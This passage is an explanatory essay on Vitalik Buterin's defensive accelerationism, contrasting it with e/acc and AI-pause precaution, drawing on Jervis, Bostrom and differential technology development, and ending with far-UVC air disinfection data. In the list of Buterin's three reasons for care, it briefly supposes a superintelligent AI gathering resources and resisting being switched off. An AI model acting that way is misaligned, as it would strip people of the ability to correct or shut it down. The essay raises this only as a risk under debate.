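# Defensive accelerationism (d/acc): a middle position between technological acceleration and precaution

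## What defensive accelerationism proposes

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a position on technology policy whose supporters want to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a central authority. They want caution about technologies that favor attackers, above all superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task). The name comes from *My techno-optimism*, an essay that Vitalik Buterin published on 27 November 2023. Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in common with no one owner). He was replying to a manifesto that the investor Marc Andreessen had published six weeks earlier.

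The name also plays on effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose members want to develop technology, including AI, as fast as possible. Buterin shares many views with both the movement's members and their opponents.

### The dispute of late 2023

Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm a16z, begins *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) with the claim that a society either grows or dies. He identifies three sources of growth: more people, more use of natural resources, and better technology. He argues that only technology can keep producing growth, because populations are shrinking across the developed world and resources are limited. In his account, markets guide technology because prices carry information that no planner has. He borrows the term "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land for the loop of markets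 and invention, and he defines accelerationism as the deliberate effort to keep that loop running forever. He says AI could prevent deaths from disease and car crashes, so anyone who slows it down causes deaths that he calls "a form of murder".

Andreessen presents all this as a philosophy of material things, neither political nor utopian. The journalist David Meyer disagreed on both points in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023).

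The first two names on Andreessen's closing list of "patron saints" are the Twitter handles of Beff Jezos and bayeslord, early writers of e/acc. Beff Jezos is a pseudonym. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, dates his announcement of the movement to May 2022. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos argues from physics, whereas Andreessen argues from economics. He draws on the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use up more free energy. Life does this, intelligence helps life do it better, and a market economy does it on the scale of a civilization. Jezos concludes that capitalism is a form of intelligence and that people ought to help the process along. He has no loyalty to biological bodies, since he thinks minds will have to move into other materials to spread to the stars.

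A commenter answered him with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients go back into the soil. The objection is fair, since a tendency in physics gives nobody a reason to want its result. But it doesn't refute much of the practical e/acc program, because the case for markets and experiment can be made without the thermodynamics.

On the other side, people who feared what the next AI systems might do generally believed in precaution, the view that a technology that might do grave harm should wait until somebody has shown it to be safe enough. The most visible call for precaution that year was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks (risks to humanity's survival), asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems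 more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed. MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023) names Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio among them. When the six months ran out in September, the institute turned to asking governments for rules in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

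In November, the quarrel reached OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He soon returned. According to *Effective obfuscation*, a Citation Needed essay scornful of both camps, the label e/acc began to enter the mainstream then. Buterin published his essay the same month.

### Stasis, and why accelerationists suspect it everywhere

Stasis is a general halt or slowing of technological change, which differs, at least on paper, from a limit on one dangerous capability. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) insisted on this distinction, stating that the letter implied no ban on AI research in general and left alone the systems already on the market.

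Accelerationists don't believe that such limits stay small, for several reasons, one of which is the burden of proof. Nobody can prove that a machine is safe before it is built, so a rule that requires such proof could block nearly anything. Andreessen likewise claims that the Precautionary Principle would have prevented virtually all progress since the taming of fire.

He also has a historical case, nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for a thousand nuclear plants by the year 2000, and the United States did not build them. Andreessen blames precaution for this, and he expects that the ideas which in effect outlawed fission will be turned next on fusion. On this view a restriction on one technology is practice for restricting its successor. (He also asserts that people invented the principle in order to stop civilian nuclear power. He offers a reading list in place of endnotes,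 so a reader has no way to check that history from his text.)

Andreessen's list of enemies includes "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "de-growth" and "the limits of growth", and he treats them all as names for one campaign that has gone on for sixty years. Someone who believes this will see any specific warning as the latest excuse for a general wish to stop technological progress.

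Jezos reaches the same conclusion from Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which relates the speed at which a population's average fitness improves to the variation in fitness within it. He argues that regulators simplify the world in order to control it. This reduces the variety of things people try and so slows adaptation, even when regulators mean only to remove a danger. He thinks that wanting to keep humanity in its present state, in a "static equilibrium", is a recipe for catastrophic failure.

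This argument has some force against planning an economy from the top, but it is much weaker as a case against every limit. Fisher's theorem describes populations in which some members fail and others carry on. It gives no reason to accept an experiment whose failure would wipe out the whole population, which is the kind the signatories of the pause letter had in mind. The accelerationists' better argument is empirical: narrow limits tend to spread. Andreessen gives only one example of this.

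### Buterin's argument

Buterin sorts these views with a cartoon, which he described in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. A boy stands on a road. In the accelerationist version, a bear is chasing him and a bright castle lies ahead, so he should run. In the anti-technology version, there is no bear, the bright castle is beside or behind him, and the road leads into a storm. In Buterin's version, the bear is there and the road forks, with one branch leading to the bright castle and the other to a dark one. The boy will be eaten if he stands still, but if he runs without looking he may end up at the dark castle.

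Buterin first argues that delaying technology is dangerous. He shows a chart of life expectancy over the past century in rich and poor countries. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but the overall rise is much larger than any of them. He concludes that even a decade of delay does enormous harm. He thinks the American drug regulator, the FDA, is far too ready to hold back treatments, because people who die waiting for a drug are less visible than people who die in a trial. He also thinks pessimism about growth has done harm of its own, and says the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s inspired China's one-child policy and forced sterilizations in India.

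The chart strongly supports Buterin's claim about the past, but it provides little evidence about a catastrophe without survivors, because people recovered from every disaster it shows. He seems aware of this, since he then makes a separate argument about AI.

Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about what makes technology turn out well, and he uses the environment as his test case. He considers climate change the big exception to a century of improvement, citing a projection of a hundred million excess deaths by 2100. But he also points to problems that people have largely fixed. London's air was deadly in the Great Smog of 1952 and has improved enormously. The ozone layer is recovering. Solar panels have become cheap. He says one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one solves.

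Andreessen could agree up to this point, since he also thinks technology cures environmental damage, but he and Buterin differ over the cause. Buterin says people brought about these improvements on purpose. Decades of public concern moved engineers to work on solar power and governments to fund it, and the ozone layer is recovering because countries signed the Montreal Protocol. In his view, the pursuit of profit alone would not have taken technology in these directions, which is what he means when he says that direction matters as well as speed.

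The Montreal Protocol is a more useful example than he suggests. It was quite a strict ban on a particular family of chemicals, but refrigeration continued because manufacturers switched to substitutes. This is a very clear case of a society removing a danger while keeping the wider technology. Other dangers may be harder to isolate, since these chemicals were a short list of compounds that chemists could name.

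Buterin considers two kinds of comparison for AI. If AI is like the printing press, the telephone and the airplane, history favors the optimists, because people objected to all of those and turned out to be wrong. But AI may be a new kind of mind that could overtake human intelligence. In that case, the comparisons are events such as humans surpassing monkeys or multicellular life surpassing single cells. There are few such events, and they are not very reassuring for the life that was surpassed.

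He gives three reasons for special care:

- **Extinction.** Almost any goal gives a very capable system a reason to gather resources and to protect itself, and humans use resources and might switch it off. Buterin grants that this is a speculative story with many steps. He put his own probability of a terrible outcome at around 10% in 2023 and at 8 or 9% when he spoke to 80,000 Hours the next year.
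- **Irrelevance.** Suppose that superintelligent machines turn out friendly. In Iain Banks's Culture novels, the happiest fictional future that people could suggest to him, the machines run everything and humans live as something like well-kept pets. Buterin doesn't want that world either.
- **Tyranny.** Old empires could not watch everybody, and a despot needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. AI could do the watching, and robots could replace the soldiers, so that a tiny group might hold a whole country and never lose it.

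Worry about tyranny keeps Buterin from simply joining the camp of precaution. He complains that far too many plans for saving the world give a few people extreme and opaque power and trust them to use it wisely. One such plan would give an international consortium sole charge of building the most advanced AI, and he thinks the consortium would grow into a small world government. OpenAI's board was then a recent example on a smaller scale. Its five members were supposed to act as a check on a dangerous company, but they acted on secret information, would not explain themselves, and lost to the company's employees.

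Buterin also ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see one body monopolize highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years. The body was a company, a government or a multinational organization, depending on the poll. The majority preferred to wait in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. The voters were whoever happened to see his posts, so the results are weak evidence about the public at large. They do suggest that, among people who follow technology closely, many opponents of AI regulation object to the regulator more than to the delay. In the 80,000 Hours interview, both Buterin and his host, Rob Wiblin, came to suspect that the technical dispute about rogue AI was really a disagreement about trust in authority.

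### The meanings of "d"

Buterin therefore wants to lower risk without requiring anyone to hold great power. The "d" in d/acc stands for "defensive," "decentralized," "democratic" and "differential."

Buterin explains the term "defensive" first. Some technologies make it easier to attack people, in the broad sense of doing things to them that they feel the need to resist, while others make it easier to protect oneself. Safety is an obvious reason to prefer the protective kind, but Buterin also claims that strong defenses make free government easier, and he uses Switzerland as his example.

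Buterin argues that people can manage without a strong central ruler where the terrain helps protect them from invasion. One of his examples is Switzerland, which gives its cantons a great deal of power and settles major questions by referendum, and where many people cannot name the president. He credits clever politics for part of the country's survival and mountains for much of the rest. He sees the same pattern in Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where the anthropologist James C. Scott described peoples who lived for centuries outside any state. He finds the opposite on the open steppes of Eurasia, where horsemen could attack from any side. Islands also do well under this theory, because the sea is easy to trade across but hard to invade across.

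Buterin's argument linking defense to democracy also draws on a failed experiment. He had advised Gitcoin, a platform that funds Ethereum projects by a formula in which many small donations attract extra money. When some Twitter influencers were among the top earners, he proposed letting people pay to *reduce* a project's funding. Many people hated it. He concluded that groups can decide together what to reward but are bad at deciding together whom to punish, and that the attempt easily turns into mob justice. This is why even quite democratic organizations leave decisions about punishment to a small board.

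Defensive technology offers a way around this because it reduces how often anyone has to decide. If computers are secure, the police have fewer hackers to pursue. If vaccines arrive quickly, nobody has to go after the people who spread the disease. If users can filter what they see, they have less reason to fight over censorship. Each of these reduces the need for a central authority, which is how *defensive* leads to *decentralized* and *democratic*.

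Defensive technology does not automatically lead to freedom. A castle is an excellent defense, but the lord who controlled it did not rule democratically. Buterin (2025) makes this point in *d/acc*, a follow-up written a year later, where he says he wants defense as in Switzerland and Zomia, unlike the castles of medieval feudalism. The 2023 essay can be read as saying that defense brings freedom with it, but freedom also depends on who controls the defenses. Decentralization therefore has to be a separate requirement, since a technology could be defensive without being decentralized. A national firewall might be one example, as might a missile shield that only one government owns.

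"Differential" refers to how the other three become a policy. A society can push protective technologies harder, so that they arrive first or grow faster, without having to stop the dangerous ones. Buterin takes the idea from effective altruists, who call it differential technology development. He admits that some inventions will be hard to classify.

### Four areas of defense

What would people actually build? Buterin divides defensive technology into the physical and the digital, and then divides each in two.

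For large-scale physical defense, Buterin cares less about missile shields than about infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis. He says most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than from the blast and initial radiation. He cites Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion.

Small-scale physical defense is mostly biology for now. Buterin imagines a world in which, within a month of a pandemic starting, people everywhere could get an open-source vaccine that local workshops can make and anyone can take as a nasal spray.

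Buterin divides digital defense by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. When they can, as when a thief breaks into an online wallet, he calls the protection cyber defense. One of his favorite tools is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. For example, a woman could use her digital passport to prove that she is a unique citizen of some country, which would let a website keep out fake accounts without learning her name.

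Vitalik Buterin uses the term "information defense" for protection against things like misleading political posts, where people don't agree on who the attacker is. He admires Community Notes, the Twitter feature that lets users attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm selects notes that people across the political spectrum approve, so one side can't win by numbers alone.

Buterin would also add tools that help groups find points of agreement, such as the opinion-mapping site pol.is, though he concedes that he is stretching the word "defense" to include them. This shows that his list is partly a theory and partly an inventory of things he already liked and, in many cases, was already funding or building. That is a reason to test each one separately, though it doesn't make them bad choices.

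### What it asks of people

Buterin addresses much of this to engineers. He notes that the AI safety movement mostly tells developers to stop, while e/acc tells them they are already heroes, which they unsurprisingly prefer to hear. He wants to tell them to keep building, and to build profitable things, but to choose their projects much more carefully. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he added that laws are only one way to change what people do, since ideas also shape what they want to make. He does not rule out laws, and writes that a libertarian who takes up d/acc would accept some government intervention now, if cultural pressure fails, to prevent a much worse loss of freedom later.

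Superintelligence is a problem for d/acc, and Buterin calls it the elephant in the room because none of the defenses he lists deals with it. He thinks a single world body would be too powerful, and he fears that many competing AIs would be unstable because one could improve itself and pull away from the others. He hopes instead to bring humans and machines together, first through tools that keep a person involved at each step, then through brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually through uploaded minds. He concedes that the later stages "get weird". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he raised a criticism he called fair, that better vaccines and safer software matter a great deal if superintelligence is fifty years away but may come too late if it is five. He answered that he gives some weight to both cases, and that people who want more time should be able to say what they want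 it for.

These proposals assume that a society can reduce particular dangers without slowing technology in general, an assumption Buterin himself has doubts about. He writes that the parts of an economy are so interconnected that slowing even one sector is risky, which is close to Andreessen's view. Yet in the same essay he wonders whether agreements to ban extremely advanced AI research outright, perhaps with an exception for medicine, might be more popular than licensing it to a few companies. Both ideas can be right only if someone can identify the dangerous part of a technology and keep restrictions limited to that part, without a world government to enforce them.

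## How defensive technologies are told from offensive ones

To speed up protective technologies, people first have to identify them, preferably before anyone builds them. A version of this problem arises in arms control, where governments have repeatedly tried to ban offensive weapons while keeping defensive ones. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the problem its classic form in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

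### Jervis's four worlds

A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The others arm in response, and all of them can end up poorer and more frightened even though none wanted a war. Jervis proposed two conditions under which the dilemma is weak.

One way to tell them apart is by the offense-defense balance, or how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. This balance involves both money and timing. If a dollar of defense cancels more than a dollar of attack, a state can answer its neighbor's buildup with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. If an army does as well by waiting as by striking first, a crisis can pass without either side rushing to attack.

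The other condition is that defense should look different from offense. A state with a line of forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them can hold its own land but can't take anyone else's, and its neighbors can see that. Where states can buy protection of this kind, the dilemma almost disappears. Together the two conditions give four possible worlds:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
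|---|---|---|
| **Defense looks the same as offense** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states have to arm and act like aggressors. Europe before 1914 comes closest. | The dilemma remains, but states can often all be safe enough at once. Most of history looks like this. |
| **Defense looks different from offense** | No dilemma, but aggression can still succeed. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, and they get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors give themselves away. |

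Jervis wrote about states and territory, but his table still applies fairly well when Buterin extends the idea to hackers, viruses, propagandists and governments that bully their own citizens. D/acc depends on the bottom row, where offense and defense can be told apart, because people who can't tell them apart can't choose which one to fund. It then aims to move as many fields as possible from the bottom left cell, where offense has the advantage, to the bottom right, where defense does.

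The conditions in the top row favor the positions of Buterin's rivals. If defense has the advantage whatever people build, they may as well build everything quickly, which is roughly what accelerationists believe. If offense has the advantage and nobody can tell the two apart, selective acceleration is impossible and the case for precaution is strongest. Different technologies can sit in different cells. An online essay, *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, adapts the table to AI developers, replacing defense with safety work and offense with capabilities work. It places us in the doubly dangerous cell, which is where AI belongs if much the same experiments serve both kinds of work.

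People can also be badly wrong about which cell they are in. According to Jervis, Bismarck's short, cheap victories convinced European leaders that the attacker would win the next war too, so they armed heavily and planned to strike first. Instead, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks the years before 1914 would have been doubly stable if the leaders had understood the weapons they already owned. After the war, Britain and France expected defense to keep winning, but German tanks broke through the Ardennes in 1940. These professionals misjudged existing weapons even with their countries at stake, and it is harder to judge an invention that nobody has built yet.

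### Differential technological development

During China's Warring States period, the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi, tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege. Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that this may be the earliest attempt to speed up some technologies to blunt others. According to the summary 80,000 Hours published with its interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, the Mohists' efforts reduced the toll of invasions until the besiegers' technology caught up.

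The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern form and its name, differential technological development, in a 2002 paper on existential risks, though later writers often credit his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a technology that was both feasible and lucrative, but he thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, if molecular machines could one day serve as weapons, he wanted defenses against them in place before many powers could build them.

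The order in which technologies are invented can matter enormously. Sandberg points out that there was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long sea voyages. Records of smallpox inoculation in China go back to 1549, and the practice may be centuries older. He argues that if people had developed vaccination before Europeans sailed to the Americas, the New World would have escaped massive epidemics, even though all the same technologies would eventually have been invented.

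*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned Bostrom's idea into advice for research funders and regulators. It recommends delaying or halting technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. Sandberg, a co-author, defines all three in his own chapter. A safety technology changes the dangerous thing itself, as when American engineers in the 1960s put electronic locks on nuclear weapons so that nobody could fire one without a code. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the dangerous thing, as a seat belt does. A substitute gives people the same benefit at less risk, as solar power does for people who would otherwise burn coal.

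Solar power is also the best evidence that deliberate acceleration works. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, after decades in which people persisted with a technology that couldn't yet compete. He is rightly wary of more famous examples such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. Each probably brought its technology forward by a decade or more, but with a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and a rival to beat.

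Buterin adds a concern for decentralization. The lock on a nuclear weapon is a good safety technology, and it works by concentrating control in whoever has the codes. Few people object to that for a bomb, but a similar lock on every computer or DNA synthesizer would give somebody control over everyone's work. Differential technological development is neutral about who has that control, whereas for Buterin it is a large part of the problem.

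Sandbrink and colleagues discuss delaying and halting technologies alongside advancing them, while Buterin puts nearly all his weight on advancing and keeps restriction in reserve. Sandberg also leans toward advancing, because researchers fight any threat to their funding and welcome new money. The word "defensive" leaves out substitutes for harmful technologies. Solar panels and the replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals are among the best success stories d/acc has, but neither defends anyone against an attacker.

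### The trouble with sorting in advance

The oldest objection to this distinction is that most useful things are dual-use, meaning that they serve both attack and protection. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis gave several examples. Criminals as well as police can wear bulletproof vests. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, since enemy planes have to come within their range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover the battlefield. Even immovable forts helped an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer march into Germany, and would change their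 policies accordingly.

Buterin ran into the same difficulty with Ukraine. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he observed that Ukraine, which had almost no navy, had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Missiles and small unmanned boats full of explosives did much of the damage. Cheap weapons that let a weaker country hold off a stronger one seem to fit the aims of d/acc, and Buterin considered whether making every island impossible to attack might be good. He nevertheless warned against this approach. Somebody goes into military technology because of a war in Ukraine, he said, and a year later something completely different is happening in Gaza. He was very skeptical of picking one player and trusting it to stay both good and dominant.

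He was right to hesitate. A boat that can sink a warship off Odesa can also sink a grain ship or blockade a port, and its designer can't control who copies it. Whether it counts as defensive depends on who holds it and where, and both can change after the design is finished. Buterin tries to avoid this problem by favoring infrastructure over weapons. He would like to see a "Starlink of electricity", with solar power for every home and village, and something similar for food and perhaps vaccines. These projects are closer to the bottom row of the table, but Starlink is an awkward model for them because Ukrainian soldiers have used it to direct attacks and a single company runs it.

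If two countries are at peace because each could destroy the other with nuclear weapons, a shield over one country's cities threatens the other, since the shielded country could attack without fearing retaliation. Jervis therefore counted city defenses as offensive and missiles on submarines as defensive, because those missiles were useful for retaliation and probably not accurate enough for much else. So a technology that only protects people can make everybody less safe if mutual vulnerability was what kept them safe.

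Some effects of a technology go unseen until it is in use. When Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, was asked whether it would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces could avoid reflecting radar. His superiors told him the work had no significant military value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg doubts that anyone else can do better, given that censors in the middle of the Cold War couldn't recognize stealth technology.

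He argues that people can foresee some of a technology's effects, especially those that follow from its defining feature. It was clear long before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be worse than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. People can also predict effects when a technology improves in small steps, so that last year's version gives some idea of next year's, or when it spreads slowly enough for them to watch what it does. They do worst with general-purpose technologies, which have long chains of indirect effects. This suggests that AI will be hard to classify as defensive or offensive, though the problem matters less for a particular vaccine or filter.

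Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, gave much the same reply to Madariaga's side at the time. He said that nobody could draw a fine line, but that practical people could recognize plenty of ground on either side of it. A committee of military experts at an interwar disarmament conference found a workable test: a weapon that can't move under its own power, or moves only after a long delay, is good only for defending one's own territory. One of Jervis's examples is the Russian railway.

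Russia adopted a broader rail gauge than its neighbors, so an invading army's trains couldn't run on Russian track and Russian trains couldn't carry an army into Europe.

### Whether more defense always helps

Even when defensive technologies can be told from offensive ones, improving defense doesn't always make things better. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then takes many weapons and the wars that still happen are long and destructive. When offense has a very large advantage, wars are frequent but end quickly. A country that starts in that situation and improves its defenses only partway could therefore make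 things worse. This is a real concern when states arm against each other, but much less of one for protection from disease, for example, because a virus doesn't acquire more weapons in response.

Accelerationists could object from the other direction that nobody needs to favor defense at all. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains a simple model that supports them. Large organizations have all the capabilities that science has produced so far, and small ones lag T years behind. Large organizations supply the protection and small ones the danger. If s and o stand for how readily science yields safe and offensive capabilities, and science grows at a rate g each year, then

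safe capabilities ÷ offensive capabilities = (s ÷ o) × (1 + g)^T

The ratio rises with the growth rate g, so faster science favors the defenders even if most discoveries are better suited to attack. With a lag of twenty years, growth of 2% a year multiplies s ÷ o by about 1.5, and growth of 4% multiplies it by about 2.2.

Suppose that AI lets small organizations reach a fraction x of the newest capabilities immediately. If x is one half, the multipliers shrink to about 1.2 and 1.4. If x is 1, there is no lag, and faster science doesn't improve the ratio.

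The model is a useful warning against assuming that slower is safer, but it has two weaknesses as an argument for speeding up everything. First, faster science also produces more offensive capabilities, and a better ratio doesn't help much if a single one could cause a catastrophe. Second, the safety in the model comes entirely from the head start of large organizations, which is awkward for an advocate of decentralization like Buterin. He would have to spread the protective capabilities widely without spreading the dangerous ones, which still requires telling them apart.

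### The vulnerable world

Bostrom himself later made the most serious case against relying on defense. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if they didn't need rare materials that only large, expensive plants can refine. If people could have set off a nuclear explosion with things they had at home, Bostrom argues, any angry person could have destroyed a city, and among billions of people some would have done it.

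His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless people first leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably make countries cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few will want to devastate civilization.

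Bostrom doesn't think that simply declining to invent things will work. Sandberg describes Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can offer unless research effectively stops. Bostrom also doesn't expect anyone to make all of humanity benevolent. He therefore turns to policing that could catch nearly everyone who would misuse a technology before they act, and a global authority to make sure that no country opts out. His example of such policing is a tag that everybody wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones whose recordings a computer checks as they come in. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved his vulnerable world hypothesis, and he admits that a tyrant could put such a system to terrible use.

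Buterin's objection to a pause on superintelligence also applies to Bostrom's remedy. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* he argued that enforcing such a pause would take something close to a world government, because a product one step short of the forbidden one would be worth trillions. Once that power exists, all sorts of factions will try to control it. He expects that some would use it against genetic engineering to raise human intelligence, which he supports, and that it could end in degrowth imposed on the whole world. He suggests that anyone who finds a world government tolerable imagine it being run by a major government picked at random.

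This is a strong argument about the harms of the remedy, but it doesn't address the danger the remedy is meant to prevent. If a bomb were easy to make in a kitchen, it would still be easy to make under a government that nobody should trust. So d/acc also needs to claim that black balls are very rare in the urn, or that nearly all of them come with a workable defense. Our not having drawn one yet is poor evidence for this, because nobody would be around to discuss it if we had. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic on this point, since defense would have to work in every relevant domain and against every weapon of mass destruction, though it allows that defensive acceleration might avert some of the risks.

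Surveillance, however, has to meet an equally harsh standard, because it would have to succeed everywhere and forever. The people doing the watching would also need oversight. Sandberg reviewed many attempts to ban or restrict technologies and found none that was completely effective. The bans that worked best covered things that few people wanted, or that needed large, expensive and visible equipment. Bans tended to fail when people could make the thing cheaply in small places that are hard to monitor, as would be the case with a black ball.

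I think Buterin has the better argument where a defense is possible, because defense reduces the danger without giving anyone control over everyone else. If no defense is possible, his only answer is restriction, and Bostrom is right that it would have to be severe. There are some options in between. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling materials and key components and applying a good deal of political pressure, without making everyone wear a camera.

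### Deciding what to hold back

Someone has to choose even a modest limit, and the failure of negative contributions on Gitcoin suggests how hard that is. Buterin had proposed them because a funding formula that counts only support would, in the extreme, pay for both sides of a war. Their failure is also a problem for d/acc, since a community that can only express approval will be in trouble when it ought to refuse something.

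One funding round on one platform can't settle much about human nature. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, mentions short sellers, who make money when a company's shares fall. People mostly dislike them, but the writer Michael Lewis made them the heroes of *The Big Short*. Nielsen also thinks people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones, and lists asbestos, leaded fuel and DDT. Those are fair examples of narrow limits, but in each case the restriction came after the harm, and a black ball would leave no chance to restrict it afterwards.

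The "unilateralist's curse", described by Sandberg, gives a better reason than Gitcoin for preferring to speed things up. It arises when one actor is enough to bring about something that affects everyone. If a hundred well-meaning laboratories could each release a risky organism, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, the chance that at least one releases it is about 63%. Holding something back requires everyone to agree, which gets harder with every new participant. The same arithmetic helps a protective technology, because one funder can pay for it even if ninety-nine others miss its value. This assumes that the technology really is protective, and if it isn't, the funder who builds it will be the one most mistaken about it.

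The record does not fully support either side on whether limits spread. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry wanted it to, so a rule presented as protecting the public can easily end up protecting somebody's business. But the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons prohibited one kind of weapon before any army had used it in battle, and lasers still came into wide use for other purposes.

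Any particular technology therefore leaves d/acc with three questions to answer:

1. Can people tell defense from offense beforehand, including after the technology has passed into other hands?
2. Is speeding up the defense enough, or could an attacker still do intolerable damage before it arrives or by going around it?
3. If something has to slow down, who decides, and does the limit stay narrow?

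## Clean indoor air and defense against pandemics

Equipment that removes germs from indoor air is about as purely defensive as a technology can be. A filter in a classroom can't hurt anyone, no matter who owns it, and a school can install one without a government's permission. A country with very clean indoor air might have slightly less to fear from releasing a germ of its own, but that advantage disappears once its neighbors clean their air too. Of the three questions supporters of d/acc have to answer, the hard one here is whether the defense is good enough.

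### Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light

People with influenza, measles or COVID-19 breathe out tiny particles that can float in a room for a long time. Ventilation replaces the room's air with air from outside. Engineers measure it in air changes per hour, so a fan that supplies three times the room's volume every hour provides three. More ventilation raises heating and cooling bills. A portable air cleaner avoids much of that cost by pulling the room's air through a dense filter, usually a HEPA filter, that traps the particles.

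Germicidal ultraviolet light disables airborne microbes without removing the particles that carry them. Conventional germicidal lamps emit light at 254 nanometers, which can burn the skin and the front of the eye and can also cause cancer and cataracts. Installers therefore aim the lamps above people's heads, enclose them, or run them only in empty rooms.

Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometers. According to *Far-UVC light* (Welch, Buonanno and colleagues, 2018), it should be much safer because biological material absorbs it so strongly that it can't get through even the dead outer layer of the skin or the outer layer of the eye. It still reaches the insides of bacteria and viruses because they are only a thousandth of a millimeter across or less. A far-UVC lamp can therefore shine on a whole room with people in it, if a filter removes the small amount of longer-wavelength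 light the lamp also produces.

The safety evidence is good but incomplete. By 2022, studies in animals and people had found no lasting harm, though no study could yet cover decades of daily exposure. Far-UVC light can also set off chemical reactions in the air that produce ozone and fine particles. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, using commercial lamps in a small conference room with only 1.3 air changes per hour. People most need the lamps in poorly ventilated rooms like that one, but ozone also clears most slowly there, so far-UVC works better as an addition to fresh air than as a replacement for it.

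### What the lamps do to airborne microbes

Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, tested far-UVC in a sealed, room-sized chamber of 32 cubic meters with three air changes per hour. They continuously sprayed the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* into the chamber and waited an hour for the airborne concentration to settle. They then sampled the air for 50 minutes, switched on either one or five ceiling lamps, and sampled for another 50 minutes while still spraying.

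The researchers converted the results into equivalent air changes, meaning the extra ventilation that would have had the same effect. In a well-mixed room with a steady source of germs, the conversion is simple:

share of germs left = ventilation ÷ (ventilation + equivalent air changes)

With ventilation at 3 air changes per hour, five lamps that leave 1.6% of the bacteria alive must supply about 184 equivalent air changes per hour, because 3 ÷ (3 + 184) is 1.6%. The same formula gives the approximate values in this table and the percentages for the portable cleaners, which Eadie and colleagues did not test in the chamber.

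| | Fall in live airborne bacteria | Equivalent air changes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five lamps, bright | 98.4% | 184 |
| One lamp, equally bright | 93.7% | about 45 |
| Five lamps, medium | 92.0% | 35 |
| Five lamps, a tenth of medium | 28.7% | about 1 |
| Portable HEPA cleaner | about 67 to 84% | 6 to 15 |

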